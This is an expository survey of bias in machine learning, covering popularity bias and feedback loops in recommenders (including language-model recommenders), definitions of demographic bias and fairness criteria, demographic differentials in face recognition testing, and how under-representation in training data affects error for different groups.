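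1. People click, buy or rate things, and the system logs it. The log is uneven from the start because some items are better, cheaper, more heavily advertised or of broader appeal. It also leaves things out, since people tend to rate what they like and cannot click on what they never saw.
2. Engineers train a model on the log. Popular items have an advantage here. A rule such as "frequently bought together", for instance, needs pairs of items that occur together often, and pairs with a niche item rarely do.
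3. The system ranks items for each user, and popular ones land near the top.
4. People pay more attention to the top of a list, so they choose those items more often.
5. The system logs these choices too, and the engineers retrain the model on the longer log.

In the five-film example, suppose the popular film gets 80 slots and people watch whatever the system shows them. The log then holds 140 viewings of the popular film out of 200, so its share has risen from 60% to 70%. If the retrained system recommends in proportion to the log, it gives the popular film 70 slots, and the lift is 0%. Measured against the log, the second round has no bias, although the first round's recommendations raised the film's share by ten percentage points. The log is therefore a poor reference distribution for a system whose recommendations affect what it records.

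The loop does not always amplify popularity bias. With 60 slots in the first round the film's share stays at 60%, and with 20 slots it falls to 40%. In a 2015 simulation, Jannach and colleagues found that some algorithms strengthen popularity bias over time and others weaken it. Evidence from real systems is scarcer. In a field test at a North American retailer, Lee and Hosanagar found that a recommender raised sales of niche products but raised sales of popular ones more, so niche products lost share and sales became more concentrated. Klimashevskaia and colleagues criticise many papers for citing the loop as a reason for concern but testing the system only once, which cannot show the loop.

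### When popularity is evidence of quality

If many people look at the alternatives and choose an item because it is good, their choices are informative for the next person, and a recommender can reasonably use them. Popularity is also useful when a system has no information about a new user. Netflix has mixed some unpersonalised popularity into its video rankings.

Popularity is weaker evidence of quality when something else produced the interactions, such as a prominent place in a list, an advertising campaign or an earlier recommendation. On social media, controversial posts and misinformation attract a lot of attention, and a click on a false story counts the same as a click on a true one. Popularity can also reflect a passing interest. Klimashevskaia and colleagues give the example of a news site that gains clicks from celebrity gossip but may lose engagement in the long run.

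Fake reviews and automated accounts can make an item popular whatever its quality. If somebody buys 50 fake viewings for one of the obscure films, its count rises from 10 to 60, level with the popular film. A system that recommends in proportion to the log then gives it 40% of the slots instead of 10%, and the popularity lift is still 0%, because the fakes are part of the log. Systems that read product descriptions are also vulnerable. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) reports that adding misleading claims such as "Sold 50k+ units" reduced the accuracy of the language models tested as recommenders by 18.5% to 24.5%.

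Even when popularity accurately reflects what people like, it does not show where a recommendation adds most. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), using evidence from Netflix, found that matching titles to viewers helps moderately popular titles most. Matching adds less for the most popular titles because they already appeal to so many people, and the least popular titles may be too specialised to match well.

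### Defining the bias by its harm

An advantage of the definition that Klimashevskaia and colleagues propose is that useful recommendations do not count as popularity bias. Some users want popular items. In a 2011 study by Steck, 20 people found recommendations less useful after only a small shift towards the long tail of less popular items. In 2015 Lee and Lee tested an algorithm that favoured novelty on 44 users of the music service Last.fm, and the average relevance rating fell from 3.8 to 3.3 out of 5. Both studies are old and small, and a later field test gave a different result. Klimashevskaia and others re-ranked recommendations on a film-streaming platform to match each user's taste for popular films, and people clicked as often as before and watched more varied films. Together, these results suggest that emphasising popular items is not always a fault.

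Under this definition, data alone can no longer show whether a system is biased. The case with 60 slots could be biased or not, depending on its effects on people. To find out, researchers would have to ask users or follow them over time, but most test on stored data instead. Two user studies from 2023, by Ferwerda and colleagues and by Lesota and colleagues, found that computed measures of popularity bias often do not correlate well with what users perceive. That is a good reason to ask users, but it also means that the definition has no easily computed substitute.

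A harder problem is that the definition counts harm to any of the parties. Schirmer and colleagues list lost income for creators of less popular work, poorly matched recommendations for users, and the departure of small creators for platforms. In the five-film example, giving the popular film 60 slots instead of an equal share halves the exposure of each of the other four, which harms their makers. Almost any emphasis on popular items harms somebody in this way, so the definition may be as broad as the one it was meant to improve on. Klimashevskaia and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that some items are unpopular because they are poor, so more exposure for unpopular items serves fairness only when there is a specific claim behind it, for instance that some artists never had the same chance to reach an audience. But that claim has to come from outside the definition, and people will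 disagree about it.

Klimashevskaia and colleagues assume that "bias" implies something undesirable, whereas a bias in Waters and Honenberger's sense can be harmless. Reporting the lift and the harm as separate findings is safer, because readers who disagree about whose loss matters can still use the measurement of lift.

### Language models as recommenders

A *large language model*, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns from a huge collection of text to predict how a text continues. It can recommend a film without viewing records, and in that case a popular item is one that people have written about a lot.

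Early results suggested that this weakens popularity bias. *Large Language Models as Recommender Systems* (2024) found less of it in a simple film recommender built on a language model than in conventional systems. Di Palma, Biancofiore and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations*, tested two models that are now old, ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They gave the models the histories of 1,398 readers, 1,797 music listeners and 603 film viewers, asked for 50 recommendations per person, and scored the first ten. The average recommendation popularity, which is comparable only within a column, came out as follows:

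| System | Books | Music | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random items | 5.7 | 31.7 | 22.2 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 46.3 | 99.3 | 90.8 |
| GPT-4 | 40.0 | 102.1 | 95.7 |
| Most accurate system based on similar users' or items' histories | 44.1 | 153.1 | 100.4 |
| Same most popular items for everyone | 138.4 | 348.3 | 182.5 |

GPT-4 recommended less popular items than the most accurate conventional system of this type for books, music and films, though the difference for films was small. It was also the most accurate system overall for books, but not for music or films. Di Palma and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 favours popular items less than ChatGPT-3.5, but their results support this only for books. They also warn that the models may have been trained on the test data, since other researchers estimated that GPT-4 had memorised about 81% of a related collection of film ratings.

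The survey *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) agrees that off-the-shelf models often show weaker popularity bias than traditional recommenders, but adds that they can also amplify it. Some studies instead measure how accurate a system is for popular and unpopular items. *RRCM* (2026) divides books from Goodreads into the most popular 20%, the middle 60% and the least popular 20%. Its language-model recommender and a rival both did better on the most popular books than on the least popular. *The Mental World of Large Language Models in Recommendation* (2025) reports a similar pattern in models' errors. Such a gap in accuracy can exist even when a system does not recommend popular items too often.

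The largest recent test on products is Monaco, Lenti and Pierri's *The Popular Get More Popular* (2026). They asked search engines built on GPT, Gemini and Perplexity models 80 Italian shopping questions about insurance, travel, fashion and beauty, and sport. Each question was asked with and without descriptions of the buyer, with and without web search, and ten times in each condition, for a total of 19,200 answers. They measured a brand's popularity by how often people in Italy search for its name on Google. With web search on, the engines named and cited brands in the most popular fifth 1.4 to 2.8 times as often as the average brand. A brand with ten times as many Google searches appeared in about 0.9 more answers out of 100, with or without web search. Describing the buyer as thrifty weakened the effect somewhat.

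Whether this is popularity bias again depends on the definition. The engines clearly put more emphasis on popular brands. But if a brand that appears in 1 answer out of 100 had ten times the searches, it would appear in only about 2, while a proportional share would be 10. By that standard, the engines favour popular brands less than their popularity warrants. The sample leaves out brands that no engine named at least five times, most of which are probably obscure, so the real gap between popular and obscure brands is likely to be wider.

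In a second experiment, Monaco and colleagues had four models rank five product pages and changed only the names on one of them. That page had an average rank of 3.21 under its real brand and product name and 3.65 under invented names, so the models favoured brands that appeared in their training data over unknown ones. When the researchers put other real brands on the page, better-known brands did no better than lesser-known ones, within the margin of error.

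*Incumbent Advantage* (Chu and Hou, 2026) found a much stronger preference, but one that small advantages could overcome. Three models chose among ten skincare products with identical ratings, prices, review counts and ingredients, one from a real brand and nine from invented ones. The real brand won all 670 trials, against a tenth expected by chance. Yet an invented brand won half the time once it had a rating advantage of about 0.075 stars, 1.6 times as many reviews or a 7.3% lower price. Across all the trials, the brand name explained 1.2% of the variation in rankings, while rating, price and reviews explained 82.4%. The name therefore acts mostly as a tiebreaker. A shopper might reasonably break a tie the same way, since a real company has a record and an invented one has none. The small size of the advantages needed to outweigh the name is more worrying, because sellers can buy reviews.

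Factors other than popularity with people can also concentrate a model's choices. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) compared Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as shopping agents and found that they gave the same products very different market shares. A product may therefore dominate one model's purchases because of how that model chooses.

Language models trained on click logs can also favour what is already popular. In *Generative News Recommendation Reproduces Popularity*, Ishihara (2026) trained Llama 3 8B, an openly available model, on about 20 million reading sessions from the Japanese news service Nikkei Online. Given the title of one article, the model had to write the title of the next. Across 193,815 different starting articles, the most common next articles in the log had 101,026 distinct titles, but the model produced only 20,689. It wrote one slightly garbled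 headline 25,840 times, for about 13% of the starting articles.

Ishihara attributes the bias to memorisation. On this account, a popular article appears many times in the training text, so the model memorises its title and produces it even after unrelated articles. The correlations fit this account but are modest, at about 0.3 between how often a title occurred and how exactly the model reproduced it, and 0.2 to 0.3 between exact reproduction and how often the model wrote the title. Ishihara also trained a version on sessions in which no target title occurred twice. It produced nearly twice as many different titles, but its exactly correct predictions fell from 2,461 to 81. Removing the repeats also cut the training data to about a hundredth of its size, so the test cannot separate the effect of repetition from that of having less data.

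## Demographic bias, or differences between groups of people

Li, Khayatkhoei and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Critical Review of Predominant Bias in Neural Networks* that terms such as "gender bias", "racial bias" and "demographic bias" identify the people concerned, while terms such as "dataset bias" and "model bias" identify the source of the fault. A face recognition system that fails more often for women than for men has a demographic bias whether its developers collected too few pictures of women, lit them badly or made some other mistake, so the term does not indicate the cause or the remedy.

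Researchers use "demographic bias" for any of three differences between groups of people: in the make-up of the data, in how well a model works for each group, and in what the model decides about each group. The groups are defined by a *demographic attribute*, a characteristic such as gender, age or ethnicity. The law protects some of these attributes.

### Differences in the data

*Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) divides demographic bias in data sets into two kinds. *Representational bias* means unequal group shares, such as more pictures of men than of women. *Stereotypical bias* is an association between a group and a label. The paper's example is that in collections of faces labelled by emotion, women are often over-represented among the faces labelled "happy".

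To measure representational bias they borrow from ecologists, who have long measured the diversity of species in a habitat. If p_g is the share of group g, the *effective number of species* is

ENS = exp(−Σ p_g ln p_g)

The result is the number of equally large groups that would be just as diverse. Three equal groups score 3, and a single group scores 1. A data set that is 45% White, 45% Black and 10% Indian scores 2.58. The random samples discussed earlier, with a majority of 95% and a minority of 5%, score 1.22 whatever their size, because the formula uses only each group's share of the data.

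Representational bias in this sense differs from representational harm. It also differs from representation bias as Suresh and Guttag define it, which applies only when a model works badly for some people.

For stereotypical bias, one suitable measure is *Cramér's V*. It compares the number of records in each combination of group and label with the number one would expect if the two were unrelated:

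χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

V = √(χ² / (n(k − 1)))

Here n is the number of records and k is the number of groups or the number of labels, whichever is smaller. For example, a data set might have 100 pictures of women, 60 labelled "happy" and 40 "angry", and 100 pictures of men, 40 labelled "happy" and 60 "angry". If gender and label were unrelated, each of the four combinations would be expected to have 50 pictures, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8, and V is √(8/200) = 0.2. V ranges from 0 to 1, and the usual rule of thumb calls 0.2 a medium association. Yet the data set has no representational bias by gender, since its effective number of species is 2.

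Real datasets can also have a lot of one kind of bias and little of the other. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues applied such measures to 20 collections of faces. Pictures taken in laboratories had the most representational bias, and pictures from internet searches had the least. However, the laboratory collections had the least stereotypical bias by gender and age, because laboratories usually photograph every expression. One of them, JAFFE, consists of 213 pictures of ten Japanese women, so it cannot contain a link between gender and emotion.

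The effective number of species takes equal shares as its reference distribution. *DSAP* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar, 2023) offers a measure that works with any reference distribution. For each group, it takes the smaller of the group's share in the data and its share in the reference, then adds up the results. The 95/5 sample scores 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 against equal shares, and 1, the maximum, against the population it came from, which has the same 95/5 split.

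### Differences in what a model does

Li and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model bias. In *Type I bias*, the model performs unevenly across groups, as when a face recognition system makes more mistakes with women. In *Type II bias*, its predictions depend on the group, as when a bank's system approves more men than women. Li and colleagues define both by outcome, not cause, because researchers still dispute some of the causes.

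Let Y be the right answer, Ŷ the model's prediction and A the attribute. A model has Type I bias if, for some measure of performance d and some groups a and b,

d(Ŷ, Y | A = a) ≠ d(Ŷ, Y | A = b)

It has Type II bias if

P(Ŷ | A = a) ≠ P(Ŷ | A = b)

Only the definition of Type I bias uses the right answer Y, so a bank can check for Type II bias as soon as it has made its decisions. To check for Type I bias, it has to wait to see who repays, and it never finds out whether the people it turned down would have repaid.

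In a hypothetical example, a classifier decides whether to accept 100 people from each of two groups, and 50 people in each group are qualified. It decides correctly for 90 people in each group. All 10 errors in group A are unqualified people it accepted, and all 10 in group B are qualified people it rejected.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified people accepted | 50 of 50 | 40 of 50 |
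| Unqualified people accepted | 10 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Accepted in total | 60 | 40 |

*Demographic parity* requires the model to accept the same share of each group, regardless of qualifications. The classifier fails this test because it accepts 60% of one group and 40% of the other. If we replace the emotion labels in the earlier example with its decisions, Cramér's V is again 0.2.

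*Equalized odds* requires each group to have the same acceptance rate for qualified people and the same acceptance rate for unqualified people. The classifier also fails this criterion, because it accepts 100% of qualified people in group A but 80% in group B, and 20% of unqualified people in group A but none in group B. A weaker criterion, *equal opportunity*, requires equal rates across groups only for qualified people.

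Li and colleagues treat demographic parity as having no Type II bias, and equalized odds and equal accuracy as part of having no Type I bias. The example therefore has Type II bias. Whether it also appears to have Type I bias depends on the measure, and checking only accuracy would reveal none.

That is no accident. If q is the share of a group that is qualified, then

share accepted = q × (share of qualified accepted) + (1 − q) × (share of unqualified accepted)

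When q is the same in both groups, equalized odds makes the right-hand side the same too, and demographic parity follows. So if two groups are equally qualified and the model accepts them at different rates, it must also be treating equally qualified people differently. The criteria can come apart in this direction only when the groups are not equally qualified. In the other direction they come apart more easily:

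| Case | Qualified (A, B) | Accepted (A, B) | Accuracy (A, B) | Demographic parity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite errors, as above | 50, 50 | 60, 40 | 90%, 90% | no | no |
| No errors at all | 50, 20 | 50, 20 | 100%, 100% | no | yes |
| Ten wrong acceptances and ten wrong rejections, all in group B | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 100%, 80% | yes | no |

In the second case the model makes no mistakes, but people will disagree about whether it is biased. Someone who accepts the definition of "qualified" may say it isn't, while someone who thinks the definition or the unequal numbers reflect past injustice will say it is.

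Li and colleagues ran two simulations to show that each type can occur alone. In one, the model predicted a positive answer for 33.3% of each group but was 100% accurate for one group and 65.3% accurate for the other, like the third case in the table. In the other, which they present as Type II bias without Type I, the model was 86% accurate for both groups but predicted a positive answer for 35.9% of one and 64.6% of the other.

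By the paper's own definition it is not, because Type I bias covers every measure of performance. Half of each test group had a positive right answer, so the error rates can be calculated from the reported numbers. The model found about 72% of the positive cases in one group, with almost no false alarms, and almost all of them in the other, with a false alarm rate of about 29%. This is the same pattern as in the example of groups A and B. The distinction still holds, as the faultless model in the second case shows, but the simulation does not establish it.

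The phrase "depends on the attribute" can also mislead. The faultless model's predictions would depend on the group in the statistical sense even if the model had no data on anyone's group. A model that used a different cut-off for each group to accept equal shares would pass the test for Type II bias, even though it used the attribute explicitly.

### How papers mix up the two

Li and colleagues collected papers from four leading conferences that had "bias" or "fair" in the title, then added related work through citations, up to February 2025. They assigned 253 of the 415 papers to Type I and 284 to Type II, and counted 25 as surveys. These numbers add up to 562 because some papers address both types. If no paper is counted more than twice, about a third address both.

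Not all of the 284 papers are about people, because Type II bias in this scheme includes dependence on any misleading attribute. One standard data set tests whether a model recognises a water bird by the background of the picture, and another tests whether it recognises a digit by its colour. Thirty of the papers deal with attributes that nobody has identified in advance. All 253 papers on Type I bias use known and labelled attributes, mostly demographic ones.

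The review supports its claim of confusion with examples. Of five papers in one of its tables that claim to address "gender bias", three deal only with Type II bias and two with both types. Of four that claim to address "dataset bias", two deal with Type I and two with Type II. Some papers on Type II bias cite the uneven performance of face recognition across groups as their motivation, which is Type I bias. Others set out to reduce dependence on an attribute but measure success by the difference in error rates.

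Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complained in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* that people widely cited two studies as evidence against face recognition, although both had tested a different kind of software, which guesses a person's gender from a picture.

Li and colleagues call the confusion extensive, but they give about three examples of each sort of mistake and do not count how many of the 415 papers make one. In their plausible history, people first worried that human decisions depended on race or sex, then that software's decisions did, and finally that software worked better for some groups than for others. The word "bias" took on each new meaning without losing the old ones.

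The meaning of demographic bias also varies by field. In face recognition, researchers use it to mean that a system performs better for some groups than for others. They don't count predictions that depend on sex as biased, because the system predicts a person's identity and each identity normally goes with one sex.

### Demographic differentials in biometrics

Biometric systems recognise people by characteristics such as faces or fingerprints. They compare two samples, such as photographs, and calculate a similarity score. If the score reaches a set threshold, the system reports a match. A *false match* links samples from two different people, while a *false non-match* fails to link two samples from the same person.

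Biometrics testers call a difference between groups a *demographic differential*. The biometrics vocabulary maintained by ISO/IEC (2022), the two main international standards bodies, defines this as the extent of "difference in outcome of a biometric system" between socially recognised parts of the population. Unlike "bias", the term does not imply that the difference is unfair. ISO/IEC's *Quantifying biometric system performance variation across demographic groups* (2024), the standard for such tests, gives no guidance on causes and leaves regulators and buyers to decide what level is acceptable.

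The standard allows a differential to be stated as a difference or a ratio. If the false match rate is 1% in one group and 3% in another, the differential is 2 percentage points or a factor of 3.

Older papers use similar terms differently. The survey *Demographic Bias in Biometrics* (2020) defines *differential performance* as a difference in the similarity scores of two groups, and *differential outcome* as a difference in their error rates at a given threshold. In the 2024 standard, "differential performance" refers to error rates, and a difference in scores has its own name. The distinction between scores and error rates matters because unequal scores need not lead to unequal error rates, for example when all the scores are far from the threshold.

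A British test shows how much the results depend on the threshold. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested the software that UK police use to search for faces in the Police National Database (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025). It photographed 401 volunteers and searched for their faces among about 180,000 police custody photographs. The *false positive identification rate* is the share of searches for people not in the database that still return somebody above the threshold.

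At a threshold of 0.8, the false positive rate was 0.04% for White people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. At 0.9 there were no false positives for any group, but the system found 98% of the Asian people who were in the database, 91% of the White people and 87% of the Black people. Reporting only one error rate at one threshold would have missed some of these differences.

Grother and colleagues also ask researchers to compare groups at a single threshold, because most real systems use one threshold for everybody. Many studies instead compare false negative rates at a fixed false positive rate, which in effect gives each group its own threshold and hides any difference in false positives. In Grother and colleagues' tests of 189 algorithms, false positive rates often varied between groups by a factor of 10 to more than 100, while false negative rates usually varied by a factor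 of less than 3.

An error can harm someone other than the person whose group the tester records. In the police test, the tester records the group of the person in the searched picture, but a false positive puts someone else, from the database, on the list of candidates. The two people often belong to the same group because, as *Demographic Fairness in Biometric Systems* (2021) notes, false matches are more likely within a group. An error can also benefit someone. In a search for passport fraud, fraudsters from a group with more false negatives are more likely to escape detection.

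The UK's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, described the finding as "historical bias in the algorithm" in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Suresh and Guttag use "historical bias" for bias that comes from data that accurately record an unequal world. NPL measured error rates but did not investigate their cause, and the regulator may have meant only that the problem was old.

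With more than two groups, testers also have to decide how to sum up the differences. The three false positive rates at a threshold of 0.8 give very different impressions depending on the formula:

| Summary of 0.04%, 4.0% and 5.5% | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest rate divided by lowest | 138 |
| Highest rate divided by geometric mean | 5.7 |
| Highest rate divided by ordinary mean | 1.7 |

NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running table of face recognition results, lists all three ratios and two other measures. The ISO/IEC standard calls for results by group but does not prescribe a single score, according to *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* (2026). That seems wise, because a ratio to the lowest rate can be very large when the lowest rate is nearly zero, even if errors are rare in every group.

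### Who chooses the groups

Notes in the ISO/IEC vocabulary list sexual orientation and political, legal, genetic, medical, societal, cultural and religious considerations as possible grounds for dividing people. They also specify that the groups come from outside the system. The data cannot supply them, so whoever runs the test has to choose the groups.

NPL compared Asian, Black and White people because they are the largest groups in the UK population and in arrest records. That suits a test for the police, but 24 of the 401 volunteers were of mixed or other ethnicity, and NPL reports no separate result for them. The broad categories can also hide differences, since "Asian" combined people of Indian, Pakistani and Bangladeshi background.

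Records often lack a suitable demographic category. Three of the four photo collections that Grother and colleagues used included people's country of birth but not their race. They restricted the analysis to 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable stand-in for race. Such a test cannot show how well the software works for, say, British people of Nigerian descent.

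Most of the people in Dominguez-Catena and colleagues' pictures were anonymous, so the researchers used a second model, FairFace, to infer each person's gender, age group and race. FairFace's developers had trained it on 108,501 photos from Flickr that annotators had sorted by appearance into two genders, nine age groups and seven races. The researchers acknowledge that such categories leave some people out and misrepresent others, but argue that a system given only a face can discriminate only by apparent gender, age and race.

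This is a good argument for studying appearance, but the second model still makes errors. Suppose it misclassifies 10% of each group in the 95/5 sample. The minority's apparent share is then 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 95% = 14%, and the effective number of species rises from 1.22 to 1.50. The data set looks more diverse than it is because most of the people classified as minority members belong to the majority.

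The ISO/IEC testing standard advises against inferring a person's group from the same sample used for recognition. For instance, a lens that makes a face look wider may change both the inferred group and the match score, making the two appear related when they are not. For sex, the standard accepts only DNA or self-report. NPL used self-defined ethnicity and gender. Testers can ask recruited volunteers for this information, but they can't ask millions of strangers whose pictures came from the internet.

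Combinations of attributes can reveal differences that no single attribute shows. In the NPL test, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black people and 3.8% for women, but it was 9.9% for Black women and only 0.4% for Black men. Grouping people only by ethnicity would have made the software seem to work badly for Black men, whose rate was lower than the rate for Asian people as a whole.

As with training data, finer groups contain fewer people. NPL had between 45 and 86 volunteers in each combination of its three ethnic groups and two genders, and dividing them further into its four age bands would have left about 16 in each group on average. NPL ran about ten searches per volunteer for people not in the database, but these were not independent tests, because a face that resembles someone in the database is likely to do so in several pictures.

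Comparing more groups also makes it more likely that at least one comparison will show a difference by chance. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons at the usual 5% significance level and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A stricter significance level reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. Under one of NPL's criteria, a system is equitable if its differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a test with too few people can make an inequitable system look equitable.

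## When under-representation causes demographic differences

Suresh and Guttag imagine two colleagues who seem to have the same problem. One trains a model on a hospital's records to detect heart attacks, and it misses more of them in women than in men. She suspects that the records include too few women who had heart attacks. When she adds more and retrains the model, its results for women improve. The other trains a model to pick lab technicians, using résumés that people had rated. It labels women suitable much less often than men. He also adds many more women to the data, but the results don't change.

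Both models have a demographic bias because their results differ between women and men, but representation bias causes it only in the first. Dividing a group's error into parts that respond to different remedies helps tell such cases apart.

### The parts of a group's error

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, use a standard decomposition from statistics. Imagine that a team could draw many training samples of the same size and train a model on each. The models would make somewhat different predictions about the same person. The average squared error for a group g is then

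error_g = variance_g + bias_g + noise_g

*Variance* is how far the predictions scatter around their own average. *Bias*, in yet another sense of the word, is how far that average lies from the best prediction anyone could make from the features. *Noise* is the error of that best prediction, which is not zero because the features leave out things that affect the outcome. (For yes-or-no predictions the formula needs an adjustment, since scatter can help where the typical prediction is wrong.)

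Adding records from a group reduces the variance in the model's error for that group. It does little about bias, which arises when a type of model is too rigid for the group, such as one that can only predict the same number for everybody. Only new features reduce noise. If hospital records leave out a symptom that matters mainly in women, the model's error for women stays higher however many women's records the team adds. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between two groups, no model can have equal expected errors for both unless it gets more information or performs worse than it could for at least one of them.

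Chen and colleagues leave biased labels out of their analysis, so the hiring model needs a further step. Suppose women's true suitability averages 70 points, but raters mark every woman down by 10, and the ratings have a standard deviation of 20. A model estimates women's average from the ratings:

| Women in the data | Expected squared error against the ratings | Expected squared error against true suitability |
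|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20²/50 = 8 | 8 + 10² = 108 |
| 5,000 | 20²/5,000 = 0.08 | 0.08 + 10² = 100.08 |

Data from a hundred times as many women gives a very precise estimate of the wrong number. If the same raters also labelled the test data, the developer sees only the middle column and concludes that the model has become excellent. Suresh and Guttag call this kind of fault *measurement bias*, because the label is a poor measure of what the developer wants to know.

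### A group's own data and everyone else's

Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, relate a group's error to the number of its own records, n_g, and the total number, n:

error_g ≈ σ_g² / n_g^(p_g) + τ_g² / n^(q_g) + δ_g

Only the group's own records reduce the first term. Records from any group reduce the second, because groups share some patterns. The third, δ, remains however much data the team collects. The constants σ and τ set the size of the first two terms, and the exponents p and q set how fast they shrink. The constant τ is zero if a team trains a separate model for each group, and σ is zero if group membership is irrelevant to the task and the model reflects this.

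Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five data sets. One consists of photographs of skin lesions, which a model sorts into benign and malignant. The error here is the chance that the model ranks a random benign lesion as more suspicious than a random malignant one. For patients aged 55 and over, the fit gave σ = 0.61 and p = 0.20, with the other terms close to zero. For younger patients it gave σ = 0.26, p = 0.13, τ = 0.61 and q = 0.30. With 4,000 photographs, 400 of them from older patients, the errors are

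- older: 0.61² / 400^0.20 = 0.112
- younger: 0.26² / 3,600^0.13 + 0.61² / 4,000^0.30 = 0.054

Changing the mix but not the total gives:

| Share of older patients | Error, older | Error, younger | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.112 | 0.054 | 0.058 |
| 50% | 0.081 | 0.056 | 0.025 |
| 90% | 0.072 | 0.062 | 0.010 |

Under-representation explains more than half of the gap in the first row, because equal shares of the photographs remove that much. Raising the older patients' share to 90% removes more than half of the remaining gap, but leaves a gap of 0.010. Adding photographs also reduces error slowly. With an exponent of 0.20, halving the older patients' error takes 2⁵ = 32 times as many photographs of them.

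These figures are more useful for illustrating the formula than for describing skin lesions. Rolf and colleagues warn against reading the fitted values literally, because quite different values can fit the data about as well. The fit also puts δ at almost zero for both groups, which would mean that enough photographs could remove all error. Chen and colleagues also had difficulty estimating the level at which error will settle, because the part of the error that shrinks with more data usually dominates at practical sample sizes.

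The formula also gives the sample mix with the lowest average error across the whole population. In the earlier example, the minority is 5% of the population, and a team estimates each group's average blood measurement separately from a total sample of 1,000 people. A proportional sample gives a squared error, averaged over the population, of 0.20, and so do equal groups of 500. The minimum is about 0.14, when the minority makes up 19% of the sample. Over-representing a small group can therefore lower the population's average error, provided that the groups are about equally hard to learn.

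In practice the groups rarely are, so Rolf and colleagues tried to find the best mix from a pilot sample. They took 2,500 reviews each of history and fantasy books, fitted the formula and used it to choose the mix for a larger sample. In ten trials, this gave a lower average error for the worse-off genre than equal or proportional shares did, without raising the overall error. But for the largest sample, one genre's recommended share ranged from almost nothing to 82%, so any one pilot could be badly wrong.

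They also tested whether giving a small group's records more weight could replace collecting more of them. With images, this helped most when a group had almost no records, though it helped less than a better mix of records from each group. With book reviews, it increased the error.

### Medical images by sex and age

The best-known experiment on purposely unbalanced data comes from *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues, 2020). It used the public NIH collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, labelled for 14 diseases. Each training set had 48,568 images, of which 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% came from women, and the experiment was repeated on 20 random splits. Models trained on only one sex did worse on the other. Even models trained on a 25/75 mix did significantly worse on the smaller group than models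 trained on an equal mix. Models trained on an equal mix did about as well on each sex as models trained on the same number of images from that sex alone. A second collection, CheXpert, showed the same pattern.

*Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) repeated the test on the same two collections, and its results make the case for balancing the data less clear. Some patients in the NIH collection had as many as 184 X-rays, so Weng and colleagues kept one per patient. They then trained models on 0%, 50% and 100% women. The proportion of women still affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, but for pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, it did not determine which sex got more accurate results. On NIH, the model was more accurate for men even when trained only on women, while on CheXpert it was more accurate for women.

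One proposed explanation was that breast tissue obscures the lungs, but the gap remained when Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two fifths of every image. They also trained models on each collection and tested them on the other, and found a large gap only when they tested on NIH, whichever collection the model was trained on. Because the gap depended on the test data, it is unlikely to come from the mix of men and women in the training data.

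Faulty labels are one possible cause, since software extracted them from radiologists' reports and often marked ill patients as having no finding. Another is the chest drain, a tube that doctors use to treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found drains in 49.5% of the men and 42.8% of the women in a sample of NIH patients with pneumothorax. A model that learned to rely on the tube would miss a larger share of the women, however many women it trained on.

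The newest of these studies, on skin lesions, has different results for sex than for age. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) built seven training sets of 3,528 images each, ranging from all men to all women, and tested every model on the same mix of both sexes. The models did better on men when men made up at least 75% of the training images. With equal shares, or with 75% or 95% women, the standard model did equally well on both sexes. About 176 images of men were therefore enough for it to do as well on men as on women, but 882 images of women (25%) were too few to prevent a gap in favor of men.

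For age, Raumanns and colleagues compared a young, an even and an old training mix over five age bands. Patients aged 50 or under always had the best results, even when they supplied only 5% of the training images. The old mix had about half as many images as the young one, which makes their overall scores hard to compare, but the order of the age groups did not change. The researchers ran no significance tests because they had only five runs per mix.

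They also define representation bias "strictly as demographic bias", meaning any imbalance of age, sex or similar attributes in the training set. Their own results are a good reason to keep the two terms separate, since the age gap remains after that imbalance is removed. They cite a similar case in which Klingenberg and colleagues trained a model to detect Alzheimer's disease from brain scans of equal numbers of men and women, and it performed markedly better for women.

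### Faces by ethnicity

Huber, Boutros and Damer (2025), in *Frequency Matters*, trained five face recognition models. The first used about 1.2 million pictures of 28,000 people, a quarter of them from each of four groups. Each of the others left out one group. The models had to decide whether two pictures showed the same person, and the test had 6,000 pairs per group. The accuracy in per cent was:

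| Training data | African | Asian | White | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally | 92.9 | 93.3 | 95.7 | 94.0 |
| No African faces | 80.3 | 92.3 | 94.9 | 93.2 |
| No Asian faces | 92.3 | 84.0 | 95.2 | 93.3 |
| No white faces | 91.9 | 92.8 | 90.9 | 93.1 |
| No Indian faces | 92.1 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 90.2 |

Leaving out a group lowered performance on that group by 4 to 13 percentage points and on the others by about 1 point or less. In the formula's terms, most of the loss comes from losing the group's own records and little from the smaller total. The loss also varied by group, and models trained without white or Indian faces still did fairly well on them.

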